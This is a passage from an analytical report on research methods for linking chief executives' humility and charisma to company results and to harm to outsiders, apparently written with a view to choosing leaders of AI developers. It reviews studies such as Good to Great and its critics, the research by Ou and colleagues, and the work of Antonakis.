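One problem in measuring leaders' traits is the halo effect, judging a leader's qualities by how well the organisation is doing. Malmendier and Tate give the example of AOL's merger with Time Warner in 2000. Commentators first praised the fit between the companies, then blamed the character of AOL's chief executive when the share price fell. Malmendier and Tate note that such cases are not systematic evidence of overconfidence. Colleagues' ratings, press profiles and any other measure that relies on people who know the results can have the same problem.

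A lagged design helps here because the researcher measures the trait before the results. According to the American Management Association's *The Chief Egotistical Officer*, Chatterjee and Hambrick took their measures from the second and third years of each chief executive's tenure and compared them with the company's later actions. But a company's success often continues from one year to the next. If success in year three makes a leader look impressive and the company is still doing well in year four, her apparent qualities will predict year four's results even if they did nothing to cause them. It is safer to measure the trait before she takes the job, as ghSMART usually did, or to use raters who don't know the results.

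Results can change not just a leader's reputation but also her behavior, which would be reverse causation. People in the online simulation scored higher on the narcissism index after a good year than after a bad one, while the German managing directors scored slightly lower after a good year. In both groups, the same person's score changed when only the company's finances had changed. Malmendier and Tate also suggest that a long rise in share prices may make executives overconfident.

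Matching is harder to deal with, because a bold leader's company might have done the same under someone else. Matching can also occur in hiring below the chief executive. Junge and colleagues argue that narcissistic chief executives and narcissistic candidates appeal to each other during hiring, and they found substantial though incomplete support for their predictions. Some of the apparent effect of one person's trait may therefore come from a team of similar people.

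The firm indicators described earlier, which researchers call fixed effects, deal with part of this problem. They compare a company only with itself under different leaders, which removes the influence of anything permanent about the company but not of things that change over time. If the board decides to expand in 2015 and hires a bold leader to do it, the expansion will still count as her effect. Fixed effects also remove the differences between companies, which often leaves little variation in the trait to learn from.

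Omitted causes are factors that affect both the trait and the result. Young industries, for example, may attract bold people and also have volatile profits. Fixed effects remove the influence of factors that stay constant, and researchers can adjust for those they have measured. For the rest, they need an instrument, which is something that changes the trait of the person in charge but has no other effect on the results. If a board's favourite candidate fell ill just before the appointment and a much more cautious runner-up took over, the illness could serve as an instrument. A good instrument would also deal with matching and reverse causation, but such accidents are rare, and researchers often settle for instruments that plausibly affect results in other ways.

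Exogenous turnover, such as the deaths and illnesses described above, is the more common natural experiment. Its timing is accidental, which avoids the bias that arises when boards dismiss leaders after bad years. But the board still chooses the successor, so the new leader's traits are not accidental and may be matched to the firm's situation.

None of these methods helps if the failures are missing from the data. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 leaders take the earlier gamble every year, usually gaining 10 but occasionally losing 1,000, and the other 100 always decline. After ten years, about 60 of the gambling companies have avoided disaster and are each 100 ahead, while the cautious ones have gained nothing. A researcher who studies only companies without a disaster will conclude that bold leaders always do better, although the 40 missing companies lost far more than the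 60 gained. To avoid this error, researchers have to list the companies at the start and include those that later fail. Jensen and colleagues included only leaders who had been in the job for at least two years, so their data excluded anyone who failed quickly. Jim Collins's book *Good to Great* has a similar problem because it started with companies that had already succeeded.

Finally, a researcher who tests enough combinations of traits and results will find a significant relationship by chance. If 20 independent tests all concern effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Small samples also lead to exaggerated estimates. With 42 leaders, a simple correlation has to be about 0.3 or larger to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.1, any significant positive estimate is at least about three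 times the true value, and journals tend to publish significant results.

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and method before looking at the data, which stops researchers from picking the best result afterwards. It doesn't make estimates from a small sample more precise or ensure that the companies being compared were well matched from the start.

### Two reasons a correlation may be too small

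Some faults make a trait look less important than it is. The first formula describes what random measurement error does to a correlation:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_trait × R_result)

Here r_observed is the correlation in the data, and r_true is the correlation a researcher would find with perfect measures. R_trait and R_result are the reliabilities of the trait and result measures. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than random error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

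The charisma ratings of Jensen and colleagues show how much this can matter. If 19 per cent of the variation in one judge's scores is real, averaging three judges raises the reliability to about 0.41. Now suppose that the true correlation with results is 0.3 and that the measure of results has a reliability of 0.8. The data will then show, on average:

0.3 × √(0.41 × 0.8) = 0.17

So a weak observed correlation may understate the true one. But the formula corrects only for random error. A halo effect raises the observed correlation, and the formula would then inflate a figure that was already too high. A reliable measure can also lack validity. If the narcissism index partly measures fame, a perfectly reliable version would still partly measure fame.

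Restricted range has a similar effect. Researchers observe only people who became chief executives, and these people may differ less from one another than the managers who might have got the job. A basketball scout who studies only professionals will find that height matters less than it does in the general population, because nearly all the short players have already gone. The psychologist Robert Thorndike popularised a correction for this:

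r_full = (r × u) / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

In this formula, r is the correlation among the people observed, and r_full is the estimated correlation in the whole group they came from, such as all candidates. The ratio u is the trait's standard deviation in the whole group divided by its standard deviation among those observed. If r is 0.2 and u is 1.5, r_full is about 0.29.

The correction assumes that selection was based on the trait in question and that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. Actual selection is more complicated. If people can reach the top through either charm or competence, the charming leaders will tend to be less competent than the others, even if the two traits are unrelated among managers generally. Researchers also seldom know u, because hardly anyone measures rejected candidates.

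### What a correlation means for choosing a leader

A board looking at a candidate cares more about its chances of choosing well than about correlations. If the trait and the results both follow bell curves and have a simple joint relationship (a bivariate normal distribution), the chance that someone above the median on the trait is also above the median on results is:

P = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

P is that chance, r is the correlation, and arcsin is the inverse sine in radians. P is 50 per cent when r is 0, about 53 per cent when r is 0.1, and about 60 per cent when r is 0.3. P is also the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates will get the better results. A board that always chose the higher scorer on a trait with a correlation of 0.3 would therefore pick the worse of the two about four times in ten.

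The right correlation depends on the decision being made. A board sees a candidate's score, not her true trait, so it should not correct for errors in its own measure. With the measurement error in the charisma ratings above, a true correlation of 0.3 falls to 0.19, and the chance of picking the better candidate falls to about 56 per cent. A board choosing from a shortlist usually should not correct for restricted range either, because those candidates have already been through much of the selection.

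The odds of a disaster can be quite different from these odds of doing better than the median. In the same bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.3, a leader above the median on the trait has about a 0.4 per cent chance of results among the worst 1 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for a leader below it. So even if a trait hardly helps to predict who will do better than the median, leaders who score above the median on it could be a quarter as likely as the rest to have the worst results. That depends on the relationship holding at the extremes, which a correlation calculated from ordinary profits can't show.

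## Do humble leaders do better?

The popular belief that humble chief executives get better results comes largely from *Good to Great* (2001), a bestselling book by the management writer Jim Collins. Collins argued that some ordinary companies become outstanding partly because of the character of the person in charge, but his evidence for this was weak. Other researchers have since measured humility more directly and found that humble leaders tend to have teams that work well together. The evidence on profits is mixed, and little of the research concerns harm to outsiders.

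### How Collins chose his companies

Collins's team started with 1,435 companies and selected 11, according to *Climbing to Greatness with Jim Collins* in strategy+business. Each company's shares had to have done no better than the market for fifteen years and then, after a turning point, returned at least three times as much as the market over the next fifteen. The eleven included Kimberly-Clark, Walgreens, Wells Fargo, Fannie Mae and Philip Morris.

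According to LitCharts' guide to *Good to Great*, Collins used share returns alone because his team could find no other objective standard of success. He left out companies whose whole industry had done well. He chose a fifteen-year period because few lucky breaks last that long and few chief executives stay that long.

For each of the eleven, the team then picked a comparison company from the same industry. According to Shortform's *Good to Great Companies*, they chose companies that had similar resources and a similar position but whose returns stayed at or below the market's after the turning point. The team also studied six companies that had beaten the market for a while but could not keep it up for fifteen years.

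Collins concluded that each of the eleven companies had a "Level 5" leader at its turning point. His scale of managers runs from highly capable individuals at Level 1 to effective leaders at Level 4, with Level 5 executives at the top. A Level 5 executive combines personal humility with professional will, meaning a determination to do whatever the company's success requires. The leaders of the comparison companies were often egotistical and charismatic, and quick to take credit and blame others.

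One of Collins's main examples was Darwin Smith, a shy company lawyer who became chief executive of Kimberly-Clark in 1971. Smith sold the paper mills that had been the company's traditional business and put the money into consumer brands such as Huggies and Kleenex. That was a huge bet, so Level 5 leaders are not necessarily cautious.

### Objections to *Good to Great*

Jim Collins's website describes greatness as "largely a matter of conscious choice, and discipline". His critics doubt his method could show this, because he chose the companies he studied by their results and then looked for what they had in common.

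Luck alone could have produced his list. Suppose that every company's share price moved relative to the market purely at random, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year. Over fifteen years, about 3.5 per cent of companies would triple the market's return by chance, and about 65 per cent of those would have lagged behind the market in the previous fifteen. If all 1,435 companies lasted the full thirty years, the number that fitted the pattern would be about:

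1,435 × 0.035 × 0.65 = 33

That is three times as many as Collins found, although his other conditions would have removed some of them. The calculation means that the eleven companies' share prices are poor evidence that they had anything special in common, though it doesn't prove that they were lucky. Bruce Niendorf and Kristine Beck made a similar criticism in *Good to Great, or Just Good?* (2008), accusing Collins of mining data for patterns and mistaking association for cause.

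Collins did have comparison companies, which many business books lack. Medical researchers use a similar design when they ask people with a disease, and similar people without it, about their past. This can work well if the disease doesn't bias the information about the past. Collins's information about character came largely from interviews with executives and nearly 6,000 press articles. In *The Halo Effect* (2007), Phil Rosenzweig objected that a company's performance biases such sources, so the same quiet manner can look like humility at a successful company and weakness at a failing one.

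Even if Collins was right about all eleven leaders, a board could not tell from his book how much a humble leader would improve its chances, because he didn't look for humble leaders whose companies stayed ordinary. Suppose that a fifth of the 1,435 companies, or 287, had a Level 5 leader at some point. Only eleven of those, less than 4 per cent, would have become great.

The chosen companies also did much worse later. *From Good to Great to…* (2008), by Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt, followed their share prices after the period Collins had studied. Only one of the eleven was still outperforming by Collins's own measure, and none was by a measure that accounted for risk. In 2008, two of the eleven also ran into serious trouble. Circuit City filed for bankruptcy, and the American government took control of Fannie Mae to prevent its collapse.

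Collins replied in *How the Mighty Fall* (2009) that people can still learn from a company's best years even if it later declines. He argued that sleep and exercise are still good for health even if some healthy people start sleeping badly and stop exercising. He also said that his team relied mainly on documents written at the time of the events, before anyone knew how things would turn out.

The first reply has some merit, since most of the leaders he praised had left long before 2008. But it works only if their humility caused the good years, which is the point in dispute. The second reply applies only to articles written around the turning point. A journalist who profiled a chief executive eight years into the fifteen-year run already had eight years of excellent returns to explain.

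Collins also measured success by share price, which is a problem for decisions about catastrophic risk. Harm to customers counted only if it hurt the share price, so Philip Morris qualified as great while selling cigarettes. A mortgage company qualified after fifteen good years, even though those years didn't show how it would fare in a housing crash.

### From humility to the top team

A better test measures humility first and does not choose companies by their success. Amy Ou and five colleagues did this in China. They interviewed the chief executives of 63 private companies and surveyed about 1,000 top and middle managers who worked with them, according to the Arizona Daily Independent's *Humble CEOs benefit companies more than jerks* (2014). They chose China because they expected chief executives there to vary widely in humility, which makes any effect easier to detect.

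The humbler chief executives gave their senior colleagues more power to act, and those colleagues worked more closely together. Middle managers at these companies felt freer to act too, and were more engaged in their work. One of the researchers, Angelo Kinicki, called this a "trickle-down effect".

Ou then studied American companies with David Waldman and Suzanne Peterson, using the survey of 105 private computer firms mentioned earlier, in which each company's chief financial officer rated the chief executive's humility. They predicted that humble chief executives would have top teams that share information, make decisions jointly and agree on where the company is going. They also expected these chief executives to be paid less relative to the rest of the team, which would make cooperation easier. Such teams would be better at developing new products while still getting the most out of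 existing ones, and this would improve the company's performance. According to the University of South Carolina summary, the data fitted each step after the researchers adjusted for the company's size and past performance and for the backgrounds of both executives.

Human Resources Online's *Do humble CEOs make better leaders?* reports that around 5 per cent of a firm's return on assets was "linked" to humility. If that means 5 per cent of the variance, as it usually does in such results, the correlation is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. The humbler of two chief executives would then run the more profitable company about 57 per cent of the time, by the formula given earlier.

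A long chain of causes usually produces a small effect at the end, because the effect of the whole chain is the product of its links. If each of three links had a standardised strength of 0.4, which would be respectable in this field, the effect of humility on performance through that chain would be:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

The effect on the top team would be about six times as large as the effect on performance. The effect on the team matters more to someone worried about catastrophic risk, because an unusual test result is more likely to reach the leader if her team shares information.

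The chief financial officers may not have been neutral judges, however. They belonged to the top team themselves, so a small pay gap between the chief executive and the rest of the team would have benefited them. An officer who is well paid and gets on with the chief executive may rate her as humble for those reasons.

Helping each other and sharing a vision make a team better at carrying out a plan, but a team that agrees about everything may be slow to notice that the plan is dangerous. A more useful measure for risk than closeness would be how often somebody on the team changed the leader's mind. *Sharing Strategic Decisions* (Cortes-Mejia, Cortes and Herrmann, 2021) came nearer to this, arguing that humble chief executives spread decisions across the top team and so encourage an ethical culture. If several people have to agree to a release, each of them has a chance to object.

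### Employees and smaller teams

Most research on humble leaders concerns ordinary managers, since they are much easier to study than chief executives. Silard and colleagues pooled 99 samples from earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They corrected the correlations for random measurement error, so the figures below are higher than those in the original data.

| What the researchers compared with leader humility | Samples | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval |
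|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the leader | 9 | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.71 |
| Team psychological safety | 6 | 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.66 |
| Job satisfaction | 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| Team performance | 15 | 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.45 |
| Company performance | 5 | 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.61 |
| Counterproductive behaviour at work | 5 | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.06 |

Psychological safety matters most for sound risk decisions. It is the shared belief that people can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing with the boss. Silard and colleagues suggest that humble leaders foster this belief by openly admitting that they don't have all the answers, which shows their staff that ignorance and failure are acceptable. A tester who believes this is more likely to report an anomaly she can't explain. The estimate comes from six samples totaling 499 teams.

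Trust, satisfaction and psychological safety are opinions, though, and usually come from the same employees who rate the leader. Counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working badly, is an action rather than an opinion, and it had no clear connection with humility. So some of the high figures in the table may reflect general goodwill towards the leader.

The figure for company performance looks as good as the one for teams but is much less certain. The researchers' 80 per cent credibility interval, the range in which they expect 80 per cent of the true correlations in different settings to fall, ran from 0.04 to 0.71. Humility may therefore go with much better performance in some kinds of company and make hardly any difference in others. Five samples are too few to identify which kinds of company benefit.

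Most of the samples came from Eastern countries. Silard and colleagues expected humility to matter more in collectivist cultures, which value the group above the individual, but several results went the other way. The correlation between leaders' humility and employees' job performance was 0.59 in individualist countries and 0.24 in collectivist ones. Only three samples from individualist countries measured the performance of whole teams or companies, and their average correlation was 0.20, with a confidence interval that included zero. There is therefore little evidence that humble leaders get better results from American or European organisations.

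It is also hard to separate humility from other good qualities in a leader. Its corrected correlation with "authentic leadership", a style that includes self-awareness and openness with staff, was 0.63. After accounting for authentic leadership, Silard and colleagues found that humility explained only another 2.3 per cent of the variance in performance. Because the two overlap, humility may still be what improves performance, but a board that already looks for candid and self-aware leaders would gain little from a separate humility score.

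Silard and colleagues warn researchers against confusing different things called "humility". They studied how humbly a leader behaves towards her staff. The word can also refer to a private disposition that others may never notice, or to "honesty-humility", a broad personality trait that includes fairness and a lack of greed. Some researchers treat humility as one part of "servant leadership", a style in which the leader puts followers' needs first.

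Mixing definitions of humility can change the results. Chandler and colleagues did so in an earlier meta-analysis and found that individualism made almost no difference to the effects of humility. Silard and colleagues used only one definition and found several differences. Comparing studies of chief executives requires the same caution, because a financial officer's rating, a psychologist's impression of a video and a computer's analysis of an earnings call may each identify different people as humble.

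### Why investors expect less of humble leaders

Large listed companies offer a tougher test because their profits are public and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the leader. *The case for humble expectations* (Petrenko, Aime and colleagues, 2019) used the video ratings of S&P 500 chief executives described earlier. Companies with humbler leaders did better on the stock market, but their actual performance was no better. The difference was in how much financial analysts expected of them.

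Two companies might each earn $2.00 a share after analysts predicted $2.05 for the first and $1.95 for the second, which has the humbler chief executive. Although the companies are equally profitable, the first company's shares fall because it disappointed investors, and the second's rise because it beat expectations. Petrenko and colleagues call the second company's advantage an "expectation discount".

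The discount has two possible explanations. Analysts may mistake humility for a lack of ability and expect too little of humble leaders. Or humble leaders may give realistic forecasts while others exaggerate, which leads analysts to expect too much of the others. The share-price result cannot show which explanation is right, but Cindy Muir, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame whose experiments are described below, thinks that humble chief executives do tend to be more realistic. If so, that would be encouraging for risk decisions, because someone who does not exaggerate next quarter's profits may also be less likely to play down the chance of an accident.

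Analysts do respond well to some signs of humility. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why CEOs need to show more humility when results are poor* describes a study of more than 35,000 earnings calls between 2002 and 2013. When chief executives blamed bad results on something inside the company, analysts raised their profit forecasts after the call. The researchers think analysts saw these explanations as a sign of integrity. Perhaps analysts reward leaders who admit a particular mistake but doubt those who seem unassuming in general.

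Investors show similar doubts when a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Before the sale, its executives tour the country to persuade investors to buy. Petrenko and other researchers asked trained psychologists to rate chief executives from their interviews and speeches during these tours. The Strategic Management Society reported in 2023 that companies with humbler chief executives had more underpricing, meaning they sold their shares for less than investors were soon willing to pay. If a company sells 10 million shares at $20 and the price reaches $25 on the first day, it has given up $50 million. Companies with humbler chief executives also had a wider range of proposed prices before the sale, a sign that investors were unsure what the companies were worth. Companies with charismatic chief executives got higher prices for their shares.

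In both cases investors seem to have started with a low opinion of companies with humble leaders and then raised it. Owners lose money if they sell shares while that opinion is low, and gain if they buy before it rises. Neither result is evidence about whether the leader makes good decisions. Petrenko advised companies against choosing a chief executive for humility alone, and suggested sending a more charismatic colleague to meet investors.

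Petrenko's result also complicates the more favourable findings from smaller companies. In a private firm with a few hundred employees, the chief executive knows most of the managers, and her manner can affect how they all work. At an S&P 500 company, many layers of management separate her from the people doing the work, so the effect on profits may be weaker. Ou, Waldman and Peterson said their findings might not hold in larger listed firms. The two sets of researchers also used different raters.

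### Harm to outsiders

The study most relevant to this report is *CEO Humility and Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, which Amy Ou and four other researchers published in 2024. It measured companies' irresponsible behaviour towards the public, customers or others affected by their business, rather than their profits. The paper cites news reports of incidents such as Volkswagen's emissions scandal, Uber self-driving cars running red lights in California, and a passenger being dragged off a United Airlines plane.

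The researchers expected humble chief executives to have fewer such incidents because they should care more about protecting the people their companies affect, and should process information more systematically instead of trusting their first impressions. Both are part of a sound risk decision as defined earlier. The researchers also expected humble leaders to be more likely to correct the problem after an incident.

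They tested this on the Fortune 500 companies whose earnings calls they had analysed, using 1,243 yearly observations. The results mostly supported their predictions. The humbler the chief executive sounded on those calls, the fewer incidents the company had, and the more likely it was to put things right. These links were stronger in industries where incidents were common. They were also stronger where women and members of racial minorities made up more of the top team, perhaps because a leader who listens benefits more from colleagues who see things differently.

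This is better evidence than profits for choosing the leaders of AI developers, because the harm fell on people outside the company. It also comes from large companies, where Petrenko and colleagues found no effect of humility on performance. Humility could easily reduce harm to outsiders without raising profits.

Still, the result is an association, and differences between the companies that choose humble leaders and those that don't could explain it. A board that takes ethics seriously may appoint a humble chief executive and also insist on strict internal controls. The best check would be to compare successive leaders of the same company, but the data cover 275 leaders at 197 companies, so at least 119 companies had only one chief executive throughout. Most of what researchers can learn from these data therefore comes from comparing different companies.

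Using earnings calls to measure humility also raises doubts, especially about the finding on corrections. After a scandal, lawyers and public relations staff may advise a chief executive both to sound contrite and to compensate the victims. Her words and the company's actions would then go together however humble she was. The finding on how often incidents occur is less affected. If scandals make leaders sound humbler, companies with more scandals should have humbler-sounding leaders, but Ou and her colleagues found the opposite.

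It is hardest to generalise from these incidents to catastrophes. Researchers could study the incidents only because they were common enough to count, and the link with humility was weaker in industries where incidents were rare. A leader who prevents small scandals might also prevent a great disaster if both begin with someone ignoring a warning. But a disaster can also come from a danger that nobody in the company has recognised, in which case a humble leader has no warning to listen to.

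Ou was an author of all three of the main studies that connect chief executives' humility with their teams, company results and irresponsible conduct. The findings would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the original idea repeated the work and got the same results.

### The costs of humility

Humility can make a leader look less able. Muir and Laura Hayes-Jones tested this in five experiments with more than 1,300 people, according to Lab Manager's *Humility Is a Double-Edged Sword for Some Leaders, Study Shows*. In the first two, participants worked with a leader who either acted humbly or didn't. In the other three, they read about one. The researchers used phrases from real leaders, and the humble leader would admit mistakes or credit subordinates for a success.

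Participants thought the humble leaders were warmer and kinder, but also less competent, independent and influential. These impressions roughly cancelled out, so they rated humble and less humble leaders about equally effective. Humility hurt a leader's reputation more after a success than after a failure, which had already harmed it.

The researchers decided which leader each participant saw, so the leader's behaviour must have caused the difference in opinion. This is an advantage over the surveys, but the participants barely knew the leader they were judging. Employees who have worked for a humble leader for years can see whether she is competent, so they may stop relying on her manner to judge that.

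A board risks resembling the participants more than the employees. It may know an outside candidate only from a few interviews, in which a rival who claims every success will look stronger. A humble chief executive may have the same difficulty when she has to persuade investors who don't know her well that a product should be delayed. If they doubt her competence, they may attribute her caution to weakness, even when she has excellent reasons for it.

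Humility might also slow decisions, since consulting people and considering their objections takes time. The studies described here did not measure how long decisions took, so this is unproven. In the study of digital ventures mentioned earlier, humbler leaders invested more when new competitors were entering their industry, which is some evidence against it.

How much slowness would matter depends on the decision. If a company spends an extra week discussing a release, it loses a week's revenue and perhaps some of its lead. Once a dangerous system is in use, taking an extra week to decide whether to stop it could be disastrous. An organisation can avoid that delay by agreeing in advance who may stop the system and on what evidence.

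A leader also needs to act on what she has heard. Silard and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that resilient leaders need the courage to make unpopular decisions as well as the humility to listen. A chief executive who sincerely thanks the testers for their warning and then gives in to her investors has not made a sound decision. Collins's Level 5 leaders had will as well as humility, but the direct tests measured humility and not will, so they don't show whether he was right about the combination.

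### Low-profile leaders

None of this evidence shows that leaders who avoid publicity do better or take more care. Collins's work can give that impression because he judged character largely from press coverage, and a leader who seldom appears in the press will have few boastful quotations there. A chief executive may refuse interviews because she is humble, because she is bad at them, or because she has something to hide.

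The later studies could not settle the question because they did not measure publicity. Financial officers and employees rated how leaders behaved towards colleagues, which has nothing to do with fame. Petrenko and colleagues needed video of every chief executive they studied, so their data excluded anyone who never appeared on camera. The study of modesty on earnings calls comes closest to measuring public manner. It covered more than 5,800 calls at 450 companies from 2007 to 2011, according to Who's On The Move's *Companies profit from C-Suite modesty, Clemson study shows*, but all the executives on those calls were speaking in public.

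To test whether a low profile matters, researchers would have to count each leader's public appearances, measure her humility separately, and see which of the two predicted her decisions. Until someone does this, a board has no good reason to prefer a candidate with a low profile to a well-known one who listens.

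## Do charismatic leaders do better?

Investors expect less of humble chief executives and pay more for new shares in companies with charismatic ones, but studies of large firms have mostly found no direct link between charisma and profit. There is better evidence that charisma makes people work harder and wins over analysts, investors and boards.

### From a speech to extra work

Jacquart and Antonakis's *When does charisma matter for top-level leaders?* describes charismatic leaders as taking a moral position, setting a high goal, expressing confidence that the group can reach it, and using language vivid enough for people to picture the result. Suppose the chief executive of a heart monitor company wants a new model finished by spring. Instead of offering her staff a bonus, a charismatic executive might tell them about a patient whose old monitor missed a heart attack, say that nobody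 should die that way, and add that they can prevent it.

An engineer on a fixed salary may stay an hour late for no extra pay if she has adopted her group's goal as her own and sees herself as part of the group. Researchers call this shared identity. *The Value of Speaking for Us* (2021) looked for signs of it in how chief executives talk. Companies whose leaders said "we" more often had a higher return on assets and more sales per employee, but showed no sign of a higher return on sales. How often leaders said "I" was unrelated to results. Leaders may say "we" more when their company is doing well, so the association doesn't show that the language helped.

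In *Just Words? Just Speeches?* (2022), John Antonakis, Giovanna d'Adda and colleagues hired temporary workers to prepare letters for a charity's fundraising campaign. Some workers heard an ordinary speech about the job, and others heard a charismatic one. Those who heard the charismatic speech produced about 17 per cent more, an increase similar to that from financial incentives.

This is the best evidence for charisma, because the researchers decided who heard which speech and measured output rather than opinions. But the job was short, so the result doesn't show whether staff would still respond after years of speeches from the same chief executive. The work was also simple, and nobody had to decide whether the letters should be sent. A speech may make people work harder on a bad plan as well as a good one. If a rousing speech led a company to stake 17 per cent more on the gamble described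 earlier, the expected loss would grow from 40.5 to about 47.4.

### What the questionnaires measure

Most studies of chief executives rely on ratings by colleagues or employees rather than on analysis of speeches. Antonakis and his colleagues object that the usual questionnaires define charisma by its effects. On one common scale, for example, raters judge whether the leader "influences others by developing mutual liking and respect". A leader who scores well on that already influences people, so finding that charismatic leaders are influential adds very little.

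Jacquart and Antonakis counted what leaders say instead. They looked for nine techniques:

- metaphors
- rhetorical questions
- stories
- contrasts
- lists of three
- statements of moral conviction
- statements of what the audience feels
- ambitious goals
- confidence that the audience can reach them

Two trained students went through 48 speeches by American presidential candidates sentence by sentence, with the candidates' names and parties masked. The students' totals correlated at about 0.9.

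Such a count doesn't depend on whether the speech succeeded, but speechwriters supply many of the metaphors. In a comparison of several speeches by each of six candidates, lasting differences between the speakers explained only about a third of the variation in the count that remained after adjusting for a speech's length and whether it accepted a nomination. Antonakis has also trained managers to use these techniques, so a high count may reflect coaching more than a stable trait.

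The halo effect can also distort ratings. The sociologist Max Weber, who brought the idea of charisma into the study of leadership, thought that leaders needed repeated success to keep their charisma. *New insights on CEO charisma attribution in companies of different sizes* (Michaelis, Kunze and Bruch, 2014) tested whether success alone can make a leader look charismatic. Its 92 participants, mostly students, were asked to imagine working for a German software company and read an invented annual report describing either a success or a failure. Those who read about the success rated the chief executive roughly half a standard deviation more charismatic.

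Michaelis and colleagues then surveyed 69 German companies and found the same link between past performance and charisma ratings, but only in the large ones. They had expected it to be stronger there because few employees of a large company deal with the chief executive, so most have to judge her by something else. Jacquart and Antonakis found a much weaker effect when people in an experiment heard a statement from the chief executive as well as news about the company. The news about performance explained only about four additional percentage points of the variance in charisma ratings. Ratings from people who work closely with a leader are therefore more trustworthy than ratings from other employees of a large company.

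### Charisma and profits

The main study to find a link with profits is Waldman, Ramírez and colleagues (2001), in *Does leadership matter?*, which covered 48 Fortune 500 firms. The researchers expected charisma to matter more when people were unsure about the business environment. They could test this with an equation of the following kind:

performance = a + b × charisma + c × uncertainty + d × charisma × uncertainty

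In this equation, one more point of charisma changes performance by b + d × uncertainty. If b is close to zero and d is positive, charisma makes almost no difference in a stable business but matters more as uncertainty rises. Waldman and colleagues found this sort of pattern, with charisma predicting performance in later years only at firms whose top managers saw their surroundings as uncertain.

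Forty-eight firms are very few for a test like this, so the study may exaggerate a small effect.

*Does CEO charisma matter?* (Agle, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2006) used a larger sample of 770 surveys from top managers who worked under 128 chief executives of major American corporations. Chief executives whose companies had performed well were later rated as more charismatic by their colleagues, but these ratings were not associated with how the companies performed afterwards. The study also found no effect of charisma under uncertainty.

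A sample of 128 would detect a true correlation of 0.3 more than nine times in ten, but one of 0.1 only about one time in five. The study is therefore strong evidence against a large effect of charisma on performance, but provides little evidence either way about a small one.

The two studies may have produced different results on uncertainty because they measured it differently. Waldman and colleagues asked managers how uncertain conditions seemed, while Agle and colleagues used an objective measure. Charisma could matter most to people who feel uncertain, whether or not their industry is unusually volatile. But the earlier result could also be due to chance, which is a serious possibility given the difference in sample size.

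*CEO charisma, compensation, and firm performance* (Tosi, Misangyi and colleagues, 2004) followed Fortune 500 companies over ten years, using charisma ratings from finance chiefs and heads of human resources. Charismatic chief executives had higher total pay, but charisma had no direct link with any measure of company performance. It was associated with shareholder value only under highly uncertain conditions. Share prices depend on what investors expect, so a persuasive leader could raise them without making the business more profitable.

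Donald Hambrick, one of the founders of upper echelons theory, commented on the pay finding in the University of Florida's *UF Study* (2002). He thought charisma "dazzles even the board" but might have no substantive effects. However, the companies' earlier performance could also explain the finding, since good years can lead a board to raise the chief executive's pay and her colleagues to see her as charismatic. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Tosi and colleagues did not adjust for earlier performance. The absence of any direct link between charisma and performance is some evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't rule it out.

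### An indirect route

Charisma might still help a company by changing how other managers lead. *The missing link?* (2015) examined this in 150 German companies with 20,639 employees. The researchers proposed that a charismatic chief executive encourages managers throughout the company to inspire their own staff. The chief executive and these managers then both give employees a stronger sense of what makes the company distinctive, which improves performance. The data were consistent with this explanation.

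strategy+business' *Reconsidering the Charismatic CEO* reports no direct link between charisma and performance. It includes some of the survey questions, in which employees said whether the chief executive had "a clear understanding of where we are going" and whether they felt the company had "carved out a significant place in the industry". The second question was meant to measure identity, but employees of a successful company have good reason to say yes even if their chief executive lacks charisma. The company's success could therefore produce the link between identity and performance, the last in the chain.

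Eric McNulty, who wrote the strategy+business article, pointed out that the first question is open to the halo effect. The researchers used four separate sources of data, but employees still know how their company is doing, which could influence their answers.

### Too much charisma

Another possible reason for the weak results is that researchers usually look for a straight-line relationship. Suppose that effectiveness rises with charisma up to a point and then falls:

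effectiveness = a + b × charisma − d × charisma²

If b and d are both positive, effectiveness peaks where charisma equals b / (2d). When leaders' scores are spread evenly on both sides of that peak, the ordinary correlation between charisma and effectiveness is zero, even though effectiveness depends considerably on charisma.

Jasmine Vergauwe, Bart Wille and colleagues found a curve of this shape in *The Double-Edged Sword of Leader Charisma* (2018). They measured charisma with a personality questionnaire and asked people who worked with each leader to rate the leader's effectiveness. In samples of 306 and 287 leaders, those with moderate charisma got the best ratings. The least charismatic leaders seemed to do too little strategic work, such as setting a direction, and the most charismatic too little operational work, such as making sure daily tasks were done properly.

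If that explanation is right, it matters for risk, because a warning sign such as an odd test result can look like an operational detail at first, and a leader who is bored by such details may never ask about it. But the ratings were still opinions, and most managers never face a decision about a catastrophe. The questionnaire also came from a test designed to find traits that can damage a career, and its charisma score combined scales with names such as "bold" and "mischievous". Self-importance or recklessness may therefore partly explain the decline at the top of the range, and a person can have either trait without being inspiring.

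### Analysts and the new leader's letter

Fanelli and Misangyi (2006) argued that researchers had focused too much on how a chief executive's charisma affects employees and should also study how it affects people outside the company. Those people decide whether the company gets money and support, and their opinion of it may depend only loosely on how well it works inside.

In *In Charisma We Trust*, Fanelli, Misangyi and Tosi (2009) studied the first letters that new chief executives wrote to shareholders. They classed a letter's vision as charismatic if it criticised the status quo, presented goals in moral terms and gave the company's stakeholders a sense of power. The sample included 367 changes of chief executive at American companies, according to the publisher's summary, *CEO charisma biases financial analysts, can hurt investors, study says* (2009).

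Analysts gave better recommendations to companies with more charismatic letters. An increase of one standard deviation in charismatic language was associated with a recommendation about a tenth of a point better. Earlier research found that a full point raises a share price by 2 to 3 per cent over the next month, so a tenth of a point might be worth 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, or $20 million to $30 million for a company valued at $10 billion. This conversion is rough, and according to the summary, the finding is hard to translate into share prices.

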